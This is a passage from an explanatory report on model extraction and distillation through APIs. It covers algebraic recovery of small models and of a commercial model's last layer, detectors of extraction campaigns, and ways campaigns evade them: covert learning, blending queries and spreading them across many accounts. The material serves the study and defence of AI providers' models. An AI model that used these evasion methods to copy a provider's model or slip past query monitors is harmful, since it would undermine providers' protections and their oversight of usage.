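They also tested a defence that alters the teacher's answers to make them poor training material. At three strengths, it lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students then trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. After that, students of the two milder versions did almost as well as a student that had learned from unaltered answers. The strongest version did lasting harm to the student, but it also left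 the teacher of little use. The teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters and all the tests were in mathematics, so results could differ for larger models and other subjects.

A provider can also refuse all requests on a subject, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity on Claude Fable, the model whose skills Zhipu gave up trying to copy. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible tradeoff for cybersecurity, where the skill itself is dangerous. But refusing these requests also withholds the skill from honest customers, and no provider could do that with coding.

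### Learning from chosen queries

Learning theorists studied a version of model extraction long before companies sold access to models. In their setting, a learner picks inputs, gets a function's correct output for each from an "oracle", and tries to reproduce the function. Model extraction follows the same process with an API as the oracle. A well-known algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 uses this approach to learn finite automata, which are very simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols.

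Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) worked out this correspondence in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a model approves every loan applicant whose income is above a secret threshold between $0 and $100,000. Locating the threshold to within about $100 takes roughly a thousand decisions if the applicants are random. Someone who can choose the incomes can reach the same precision in ten queries by starting at $50,000 and repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

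An algorithm that can efficiently learn every model of some type from chosen queries can also extract any such model through an API that answers those queries accurately. Proofs that a type of model is hard to learn give only limited assurance that a particular model is safe from extraction, because they usually concern the worst case, as do the hardness results for auditing.

A provider can make its model more expensive to extract by giving wrong answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that extracting most of the simple classifiers in one test would cost $0.09 in queries at Amazon's prices, or $3.65 if the server gave wrong answers at random. Another defence, whose errors depended on the query, resisted extraction methods that choose their queries but not an ordinary algorithm that learns from random examples. The researchers concluded that a provider might have to sacrifice accuracy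 to prevent extraction.

Someone who holds the model itself can do better than any of these learners. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proved that if one type of model can imitate another perfectly, the number of examples needed for a close imitation is on the order of

log(1/δ)/ε,

where ε is the permitted share of errors and δ is the chance of failure. For 1% each, that is a few hundred times some constant, however complicated the models are. But the theorem assumes that the distiller has the original's parameters and places no limit on computing time. It applies to a company that distils its own model, and to an API customer only by analogy.

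### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression, a common type of model, can be extracted with ordinary algebra. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied services that charge customers to query classifiers. Many of these classifiers were logistic regressions, which multiply each of *d* inputs by a weight, add the products to a constant β, and convert the sum into a probability.

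Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance *p* that an applicant will repay a loan from two inputs, years in the current job (x1) and missed payments (x2). Its formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + β)).

Anyone who knows *p* exactly can undo the conversion, because

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + β.

Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the three unknowns, w1, w2 and β.

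| Applicant | Years in job | Missed payments | Probability | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | β = −1 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0.731 | 8·w1 + β = 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0.500 | 8·w1 + w2 + β = 0 |

The solution is β = −1, w1 = 0.25 and w2 = −1. The customer can now calculate, without asking the bank, that an applicant with ten years in the job and two missed payments has a 38% chance of repaying.

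In general, *d* + 1 answers are enough, provided none of the equations follows from the others. Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public data as stand-ins for a company's models, then extracted them. The logistic regressions with two possible outcomes took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service. The copies gave the same classification as the originals for every input tested. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the original was trained on, so a customer could spend pennies to copy a model that was expensive to train.

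An auditor could use the payroll's row method here almost unchanged. Each answer is a row with a column for every weight and one for β, and the auditor can tell exactly when the next answer would complete the solution. To prevent that for a model with 40 inputs, the service could answer only 40 independent queries from all customers combined. After that, it could answer only queries whose answers follow from earlier ones. This limit is easy to calculate, but a lender with thousands of applicants could not use the service.

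Returning only a label, such as "approve" or "reject", hides a model's exact probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several types of model from labels alone with over 99% agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with probabilities. Explanations can also help an extractor, such as when a bank tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes recent proofs that limit how many such explanations an extractor needs to recover a linear classifier.

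The equations become harder to solve as models grow. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. At the same rate of five queries per parameter, copying a language model with seven billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, and the solver might still not find the right answer. Exact methods for larger networks fail on commercial language models because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, these models take words as inputs and contain components that the methods can't handle.

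### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues avoided this obstacle in 2024 by recovering only the last layer, the matrix **W** that turns the model's internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and an internal list of 4,096 numbers. Because the last layer is linear, every full set of 32,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of **W**, so the scores are not independent of one another.

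After enough prompts, each new list of scores is therefore a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists before this happens is *h*, the rank of the table of scores. With Pythia 1.4B, another open model, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the correct value of *h*. The lists also determine **W**, except for changes that an opposite change in the internal list would cancel out.

Recovering the layer cost from about $4 for ada to an estimated $8,000 for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo. In LLaMA 7B, that layer contains about 131 million numbers, or roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because the rest of the model is not linear.

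At the time, OpenAI's API showed only the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By using the two features together, customers could work out the remaining scores. The researchers suggested, among other remedies, banning the use of both in one request, which would have made the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI and Google then made similar changes to their APIs.

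Carlini and colleagues also considered a form of query auditing that caps the number of score adjustments for any one prompt, but they saw several drawbacks. If the provider set the cap according to *h*, anyone who worked out the cap from the provider's refusals would learn *h*. The provider would also need a shared record of everyone's queries, which would create privacy risks.

A model's last layer is more like a salary in a database than a skill, because it consists of particular numbers. Most customers can get useful text without the options that exposed those numbers, so OpenAI and Google could make the leak smaller or more expensive to exploit by giving up some features. These changes do little to stop an extractor from training a student model on the text.

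### Language models simple enough to analyse

Liu and Moitra (2024) proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an algorithm can learn a language model's entire behaviour from queries if the model has a simple enough structure. One example is a program that writes a weather diary, recording each day as wet or dry. It keeps track of a hidden season, rainy or dry, which sets the chance of rain and occasionally changes. However long the diary is, its past entries help predict future ones only through the probability that the current season is rainy.

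This program is a hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model, with two hidden states. Its predictions form a table with a column for every possible beginning of the diary and a row for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. Every column is a mixture of the same two probability distributions over continuations, one for each season, so the table has rank 2. A language model has rank *S* if its table has rank at most *S* no matter where the text is split into a beginning and a continuation.

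Liu and Moitra assume that the extractor can choose the beginning of a text and receive a random continuation, without probabilities. Their algorithm produces a close copy of any low-rank language model. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn all hidden Markov models from random samples alone, so being able to choose the beginnings is essential.

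A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. If it equaled the product of a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of 1,000 tokens, it would be 50 billion. Hidden Markov models are also too simple to write meaningful text, so the theorem does not cover the models that companies sell.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar structure in modern models using logarithms of probabilities. Carlini's argument shows that a table of these logarithms has low rank when it covers only the next token. Golowich and colleagues built tables that covered longer continuations, with up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, for a range of open models. Low-rank approximations fit all of these tables well.

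The approximation did not get noticeably worse as the tables grew. The importance of each component fell roughly in proportion to 1/*i*^α, where *i* is its position. If α is above 0.5, a fixed number of components gives a fixed accuracy at any table size, but if α is lower, the number has to grow with the table. The value of α was about 0.54 for OLMo-7b and about 0.37 for a smaller, untrained OLMo model, so the structure seems to come from learning language.

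*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning models with approximately this structure. The algorithm assumes that the API returns a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that did.

The theorem also requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank *d* increases, in proportion to 1/*d*^C for some large constant C. In the open model they measured, it fell at about 1/*d*^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high. They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable sentences, though at least one was oddly worded, with a baby bear who "soundly looked down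 the newspaper".

That is far from copying Claude or GPT-6. But this gap protects providers less than it might seem, because someone trying to extract a coding skill doesn't need to copy the model faithfully or prove that their method works.

### A limit on what a series of answers reveals

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to give language models something like a database's leakage budget. They were concerned with dangerous knowledge, which someone may be able to piece together from answers that are each harmless. They measure leakage by how much more strongly the asker comes to believe a forbidden answer. If the asker's confidence in it rises from *p* to *p*′, the leakage is

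*p*′ · ln(*p*′/*p*).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a rise from 25% to 50% counts as 0.35, and a rise from 25% to 90% as 1.15. If the expected leakage of any single answer is at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most

*k*ε + *D*,

where *D* depends on how closely the answers are related to each other, given what the asker believed at the start. The first term is basic composition again. The second can disappear in special cases, for example if the model's answers are independent given that belief.

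Glukhov and colleagues propose keeping each answer's leakage within ε by returning the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty one otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Because the system withholds answers at random, a refusal reveals nothing, but honest customers also get only a fraction *t* of the usefulness. Suppose the worst answer could leak 1, the provider wants 100 answers to leak at most 1 in total, and *D* is zero. Then ε and *t* are both 0.01, and 99 of every 100 requests get an empty answer.

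The calculation also requires the provider to know the worst case over every possible prompt and everything the asker might already believe. A database owner can look up the highest salary to decide how much noise to add, but nobody has a comparable figure for a language model.

Glukhov and colleagues proved a more general limit that applies to any system that keeps leakage within ε, whether or not it withholds answers at random. An honest customer learns at most ε plus two other amounts from one answer. The first is large when the customer wants to know something different from the forbidden knowledge, and the second is large when the answer supports conclusions that the provider permits. A chemistry student who asks about photosynthesis can therefore learn a lot from a model that reveals almost nothing about nerve agents. If the protected knowledge is the coding skill itself, the customer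 and the extractor want the same thing, and both amounts shrink to zero. The customer can then learn at most ε from an answer, which is the same limit the provider sets for an extractor.

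## Can an auditor recognise an extractor by the queries alone?

An extractor and an ordinary customer may want the same answers, so a provider that wants to stop only the extractor has to work out which one is asking. An *observational defence* tries to do this from the queries alone. Extractors choose queries whose answers will help train a student model, while ordinary customers ask because they need the answers. Their query streams might therefore look different even if their individual queries don't.

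### Early detectors

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first detectors, which measures how much users have learned about a decision tree, much as a database auditor would. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, leading to a "leaf" that holds the result. In a bank's tree, everyone aged 20 to 60 with an income between $50,000 and $100,000 might reach the same leaf, which holds the result "approve". For each user and leaf, the monitor records the lowest and highest values that the user has tried. Someone who has tried ages from 30 to 50 and incomes from $60,000 to $90,000 has covered half of the age range and three fifths of the income range, or 30% of the leaf. The monitor combines the coverage of all the leaves into an "extraction status", giving more weight to common results.

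The monitor can also combine several users' records. In one test, ten users each ran a known extraction method. After 1,000 queries each, the status was 28% for a single user, 51% for three users together and 69% for five. The monitor has no information about who is cooperating, and checking every group of five among 10,000 users would take more than 10^17 calculations. Instead, it builds a group one user at a time, each time adding the user who contributes the most. This finds users who could copy much of the model if they pooled their answers, whether or not they are actually cooperating.

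The method needs a model with leaves whose boundaries the monitor can measure, and nobody can draw such boundaries around a coding skill. An honest customer's queries may also span much of the input space. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *PRADA* that Kesarwani's team had not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

PRADA, their own detector, checks whether a client's queries look natural, regardless of what the client has learned. They tested it on image classifiers. For each new image from a client, PRADA finds the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same category and records the distance between the two. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction methods of the time generated artificial images at controlled distances from earlier ones, which produced spikes in the curve. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances,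 it calculates a standard statistic that is close to 1 for a bell curve and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all earlier extraction methods with no false alarms. On a model that reads handwritten digits, it caught one method after 120 queries and a slower one after 5,560. The threshold was harder to choose for a model that recognises traffic signs. At 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of the team's own new methods. At 0.94, it caught every method but also raised many false alarms about a simulated self-driving car, which sent repeated photos of the same sign as it approached. An extractor who knew how PRADA worked could still evade it by sending extra queries, estimated at three to ten times the original number.

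PRADA also relied on habits that extractors later dropped. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA is unsuitable for detecting newer, more general ways of copying a model. *MISLEADER* (2025) observes that most defences still assume an extractor's queries come from a different distribution than ordinary queries.

### Detectors for language models

On text, PRADA does no better than chance. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that it raised alarms on 51.6% of streams from benign users and 49.0% of those from extractors.

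Their own detector judges a window of 1,500 queries at once, from one account or many. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the window *A* with a batch *B* of ordinary past queries. If s(*A*, *B*) is the average similarity between a query in *A* and a query in *B*, the difference between the batches is

s(*A*, *A*) + s(*B*, *B*) − 2·s(*A*, *B*).

This statistic averages zero when both batches come from the same source, and grows when the queries in each batch resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other batch. The detector sets its threshold by comparing ordinary batches with each other, so it needs no examples of extraction.

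Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of extraction queries and ordinary ones. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. It caught every window in which extractors sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% of windows in which they sent 10%, and 59.0% of windows in which they sent 5%. Large windows are essential. On five of the combinations, when extractors sent 5% of the queries, the detector caught 74.4% of 1,500-query windows but only 1.2% of 100-query windows, because five unusual queries barely change an average of 100.

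The low false-positive rate depends on customers continuing to ask about the same things. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same kind of test to WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. A threshold set from earlier weeks to give false alarms 1% of the time gave them in 11.6% of later weeks.

Khilar's own test looks for groups of accounts that concentrate on the same subject. To compare the two tests, Khilar added simulated campaigns to the log. Each campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with no account busier than a typical user. The table shows how often each test detected the campaigns.

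| Source of the campaign's prompts | Khilar's test | Liu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 93% | 60% |
| Coding dataset | 62% | 32% |
| Dataset on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary users' prompts | 1% | 1% |
| *False alarms (no campaign)* | 0.7% | 11.6% |

Both tests respond to unusual subject matter, so a burst of mathematics problems stands out in general chat, while prompts on many subjects blend in. Monitors that evaluated each account separately detected almost none of these campaigns.

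Blending in made extraction less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign. Answers to questions from the mathematics dataset raised the student's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 points, while no campaign that escaped every detector raised it by more than 4.4.

The simulated campaigns were much easier to find than a real one might be, because their 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When Khilar lowered the share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms rare. In a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05% of the total.

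### Ordinary users who act together

A detector that looks for coordinated groups will always find some, because ordinary users coordinate too. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to a chatbot with the same problems. An extraction campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Khilar calls this limit the *benign-coordination barrier*.

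In the extreme case, the barrier is a mathematical limit. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, a group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign would. A test that sees only queries must react to both groups in the same way. If it detects the campaign with probability β, it therefore raises a false alarm in at least πβ of all weeks without a campaign. A test whose false-alarm rate is at most α must then satisfy

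β ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears one week in ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test can detect the campaign at most 10% of the time.

Watching for longer helps when the campaign differs slightly from ordinary traffic. The best test takes about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks on average, where α is the false-alarm rate and *D* measures how much the test's scores differ between weeks with and without a campaign. With α at 1% and *D* at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks, and the extractor keeps collecting answers during that time.

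### Karchmer's theorem

A better detector might avoid some of these failures. In *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction*, Karchmer (2022) asked whether any observational defence could be proven to work. Karchmer calls a defence *complete* if benign clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches extractors and prevents them from reconstructing the model.

A defence with both properties could protect models that are hard to learn from random examples. An extractor that chooses its queries can need far fewer of them, as with the loan model's income threshold. It would lose that advantage if the defence accepted only clients whose queries looked random.

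For some functions that advantage is very large. A *parity function* takes a string of *n* bits and returns 1 if a secret set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is 1, because those positions contain three 1s. When every answer is correct, the same kind of algebra as the row method can usually find the secret positions from slightly more than *n* random examples. But if some answers are wrong at random, the errors spread through the algebra and ruin the result.

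Finding the secret despite the errors is the problem of *learning parity with noise*. According to *Lecture 19*, notes from an MIT course (Ozer and Yun, 2026), the best known algorithm takes time on the order of 2^(*n*/log *n*). For 1,000 bits, that is roughly 10^30 steps. Someone who can choose the inputs needs only a little more than *n* queries, because two inputs that differ in one bit show whether that bit matters, and taking the majority result over a few repetitions corrects the errors.

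An auditor could easily notice such pairs. But in *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved that a learner can benefit from choosing its queries without an observer being able to tell. Their definition has two parts:

- With high probability, the learner finds a model almost as accurate as the best one of the type it is looking for.
- A program that has only random examples can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the learner's real one.

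The second part means that someone who watches every query and answer learns no more than they would from random examples. This is the idea behind simulatable auditors with the roles reversed, because here the auditor learns nothing new.

Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learning is possible for noisy parity functions and for decision trees whose number of leaves grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. Their proofs assume that learning parity with noise is hard. One intended use was drug research, where a company might hire an outside laboratory to run experiments without letting it learn what they show. Canetti and Karchmer also warned that covert learning could defeat query monitors, citing the detectors by Kesarwani's and Juuti's teams.

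Karchmer proved a formal version of this warning. If learning parity with noise is as hard as researchers assume, then every efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness is unsound for every model that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute.

The argument compares a covert learner with a benign client that sends random queries, which the defence has to accept. If the defence rejected the covert learner noticeably more often than the benign client, it would be distinguishing the learner's queries from random ones, which no efficient program can do under the assumption. The defence therefore has to let the covert learner through. Keeping the detection rule secret would not help, because the learner doesn't need to know how the defence works or react to its decisions.

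### What the theorem leaves open

Karchmer's result rules out a guarantee of detecting every possible extractor. A detector such as PRADA can still catch extractors who don't use covert learning, and a provider may gain a lot from stopping them.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models. The covert learner for decision trees imitates a client who picks every input bit at random, but people don't write chatbot prompts that way. Karchmer extended the technique to some other distributions, but only ones where the input variables are still independent, and only for functions that depend on very few of those variables. In a written prompt, each word depends on the words around it. To copy a language model covertly, an extractor would need prompts that look like ordinary requests and still teach the student efficiently, and the theorem doesn't show whether this is possible.

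The assumption about parity is unproven, though most cryptographers expect it to hold. Some forms of covert learning don't need it, including one cited in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) in which the learner can query more than one oracle.

The theorem covers only what an auditor can infer from queries. If two accounts pay with the same card or connect from the same network, the provider can link them however random their queries look. Identity checks can also stop an extractor from opening the accounts.

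### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly legitimate requests if extractors are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an extractor, and the detector flags 90% of these requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 from extractors and about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the flagged requests would come from extractors.

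Catching the other ten extractors would raise the share of flagged accounts that are extractors only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a false-positive rate below 0.1% for classifiers that detect distillation accounts. Working out what share of the flagged accounts are innocent also requires knowing how rare extractors are.

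A provider can do much better by pooling requests from the same party. The detector flags 90% of extractors' requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones, so a flag is 900 times as likely on an extractor's request. The odds that a request comes from an extractor start at 1 to 9,999, and one flag raises them to about 9 to 100. If the detector also flags a second request from that party, and its errors are independent, the odds rise to about 81 to 1.

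Now suppose the provider has sorted accounts into linked groups and examines 100 requests from each. One group in 10,000 belongs to an extractor, and the provider investigates any group with at least five flags. An extractor's group gets about 90 flags. A legitimate group averages 0.1 flags and has about a 7 in 100 million chance of getting five or more. Among a million groups, the provider would investigate all 100 extractors and probably no one else. Pooling requests can make even a weak detector useful. If it flagged only 10% of an extractor's requests, 98% of the extractors' groups would get at least five flags.

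### Errors that come together

This calculation assumes that one false alarm about a customer does not make another more likely. The average false-positive rate gives no information about this, because a rate of 0.1% could mean that every customer has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each request, or that the detector flags every request from one customer in a thousand and none from the others. The table compares these two cases and a mixture of them for a million groups.

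| False alarms | Extractors' groups investigated | Legitimate groups investigated | Share that are extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | Fewer than 1 | More than 99% |
| One legitimate group in 10,000 always flagged, the rest independent | 100 | About 100 | 50% |
| One legitimate group in 1,000 always flagged, the rest never | 100 | About 1,000 | 9% |

In the last case, pooling is hardly better than judging single requests. More requests from the same customer only repeat the same mistake.

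Customers who test models are a likely source of such errors. In the WildChat experiments, Khilar simulated legitimate users who ran a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts. These users triggered the detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. A company comparing Claude with a rival before buying either might send these same queries.

Correlated errors can also make a detector look better tested than it is. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and the same news and homework deadlines affected all the windows in a week. Treating the windows as independent would put the false-positive rate below about 0.3%. Counting weeks instead, Khilar could rule out only rates above about 12%.

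Pooling also requires the provider to know which accounts belong together, and the queries can help identify them once some are known. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts and the campaign's size, similarities among the queries identified 96–100% of its accounts. Without that information, almost all the accounts flagged by the main detector belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

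Request timing is a separate clue that Karchmer's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for one answer before sending its next request. At most eight requests are in progress at once, and when one account falls idle, another soon becomes active. Forty independent customers would not take turns like this. In simulations of several pools, Khilar gave a detector a fifth of the accounts in each pool and had it rank all the others by timing. Within 20 minutes, a randomly chosen account from the same pool had a 92–100% chance of ranking above an unrelated one. One pool represented a legitimate company that divided its own work among ten accounts, and its timing looked just like an extraction campaign's.

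## How many answers does a useful copy take?

Limiting how many answers each customer receives can stop an extractor only if a useful copy takes more answers than an ordinary customer needs. Researchers have trained useful student models on 1,000 answers and on 800,000. If a provider allowed each customer 100 requests a day, one customer could collect 1,000 answers in ten days, but collecting 800,000 would take 22 years.

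The number of answers needed also determines how long a detector has to pool evidence. An extractor who needs only a few thousand answers may finish before the detector has enough evidence.

According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the extractor obtains and how much computing power is available for training. They also depend on what the student could already do and what the answers contain, which helps explain why published figures vary so widely.

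### From Alpaca to DeepSeek-R1

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. In a small blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, seemed to answer about as well as the OpenAI model.

Later that year, Gudibande and co-authors tested such imitations more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the imitations of ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the imitations were hardly better than the models they started from, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had copied ChatGPT's fluent, confident style more than its ability. Adding more examples of general conversation helped little, while starting from a larger model helped a lot.

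By 2025, extractors had stronger open models to start from and reasoning traces to train them on. For *s1*, Muennighoff and co-authors trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, with traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the trained model solved 15 of 30 problems, up from 8 before the training.

An auditor at Google would have seen far more than 1,000 requests, because the team sent Gemini about 59,000 questions and then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The student learned much less from a random 1,000 from the same collection. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes that most distillation similarly uses a large amount of model output to refine existing data into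 a few good training examples.

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it used a much larger dataset to train several smaller open models: about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates this at around 4 billion tokens, or 5,000 per example. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so no provider was watching or limiting the queries. The table shows how R1 and four of its students scored on AIME, MATH (a set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The size listed for R1 counts only the parameters it uses for each token.

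| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

After training on the same examples, the largest student scored close to R1 on AIME, while the smallest scored far below it. On MATH, even the smallest did well. A provider therefore can't base a limit on how many answers a copy takes, because that number depends on a student the provider never sees and on the test the copier cares about.

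*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) tries to make such predictions precise with a fitted formula that estimates a student's error from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the teacher's own error. Students with an existing teacher learned faster than students without one, but the advantage disappeared once both had enough text. A teacher could also be too strong for a small student to learn from well. The distilled students started from scratch and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. Commercial APIs don't return those probabilities, so the formula applies to an extractor only by analogy.

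### Drawing out a skill or teaching a new one

Muennighoff and co-authors suspected that 1,000 examples were enough because Qwen's original training had already included a great deal of reasoning. If so, Gemini's traces mostly drew out a skill that Qwen nearly had, and teaching a student model a skill it lacks should take more examples.

One way to distinguish these cases is to let the student try each problem many times. A student with a 5% chance of solving a problem usually fails on the first attempt, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can improve such a student by making its successful solutions more likely. If the chance is one in a million, 100 attempts will almost never include a success to reinforce.

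*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* reports that reinforcement learning was better at raising the student's success on a single attempt, while distillation more efficiently extended the range of problems the student could solve in several attempts. According to the paper, this is because distillation pushes a student to give some probability to every kind of solution the teacher uses, while reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions that already work.

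The paper concludes that anyone testing a defence should measure the distilled student over many attempts, since this indicates how good it could become after reinforcement learning. A provider that tested only first attempts might conclude that a student needed many more answers when it already had enough to improve through such training. One reason to take this seriously is that Javaheri and colleagues' student models recovered from altered training answers after reinforcement learning.

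DeepSeek's experiments show that the need for another model's answers depends heavily on the starting model. Reinforcement learning alone brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47% on AIME, while distillation brought a model of the same size to 72.6%. But R1-Zero, a far larger model, reached 71% through reinforcement learning without any starting examples.

Narrow skills also take fewer answers than broad ones. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that a developer can choose which skills to copy by varying the content and volume of its prompts. In Khilar's simulations, 3,000 answers were enough to make a small student better at mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that R1's students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds or thousands of times less on MATH. Epoch AI therefore warns against judging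 distillation by a single benchmark, because a student can do well on one test without acquiring the teacher's wider abilities.

### What the campaigns' sizes indicate

Agentic coding is a broad skill, and the best evidence about how much data it takes is how much companies have tried to collect. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude could have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes longer exchanges and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, combined. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times that amount very reasonable.

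An exchange is smaller than a training example in this kind of work. A model that fixes a bug may read several files, edit one, run the tests and try again, and each step can be a separate exchange. If a typical task took 50 exchanges, 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks.

These totals are what the companies collected, which may be much more than they needed. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than the campaigns took can give a significant uplift. Lambert, by contrast, expected the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That is three times as many examples as Alpaca used and 150 times as many as *s1*, but a leading model has already learned most of what a small dataset could teach it.

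A larger dataset doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert reports many cases in which answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly made a student worse, and he considers fitting a teacher's outputs into a training process a research problem in itself. An extractor may therefore need extra answers for experiments that fail.

An extractor that wants to keep up with the leading models also has to collect new answers whenever a better model appears, which gives an auditor more than one chance to notice. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

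### Full traces and summaries

The number of answers an extractor needs depends on how much a student model learns from each one. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a comparison that Anthropic published in October 2026 of students that had learned from Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, students trained on Claude's full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, while those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

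The difference of 8.6 points measures what the full traces add to the summaries. The students' total gain from Claude depends on their starting scores. The summaries supplied most of a student's improvement if it could already solve 40% of the problems, but very little if it could already solve 70%. An auditor would also want to know how many summarised answers it takes to replace one full trace, but two final scores aren't enough to work that out. If training on ten summaries helped as much as training on one trace, hiding the traces would multiply the extractor's queries by ten and make a campaign much easier to notice.

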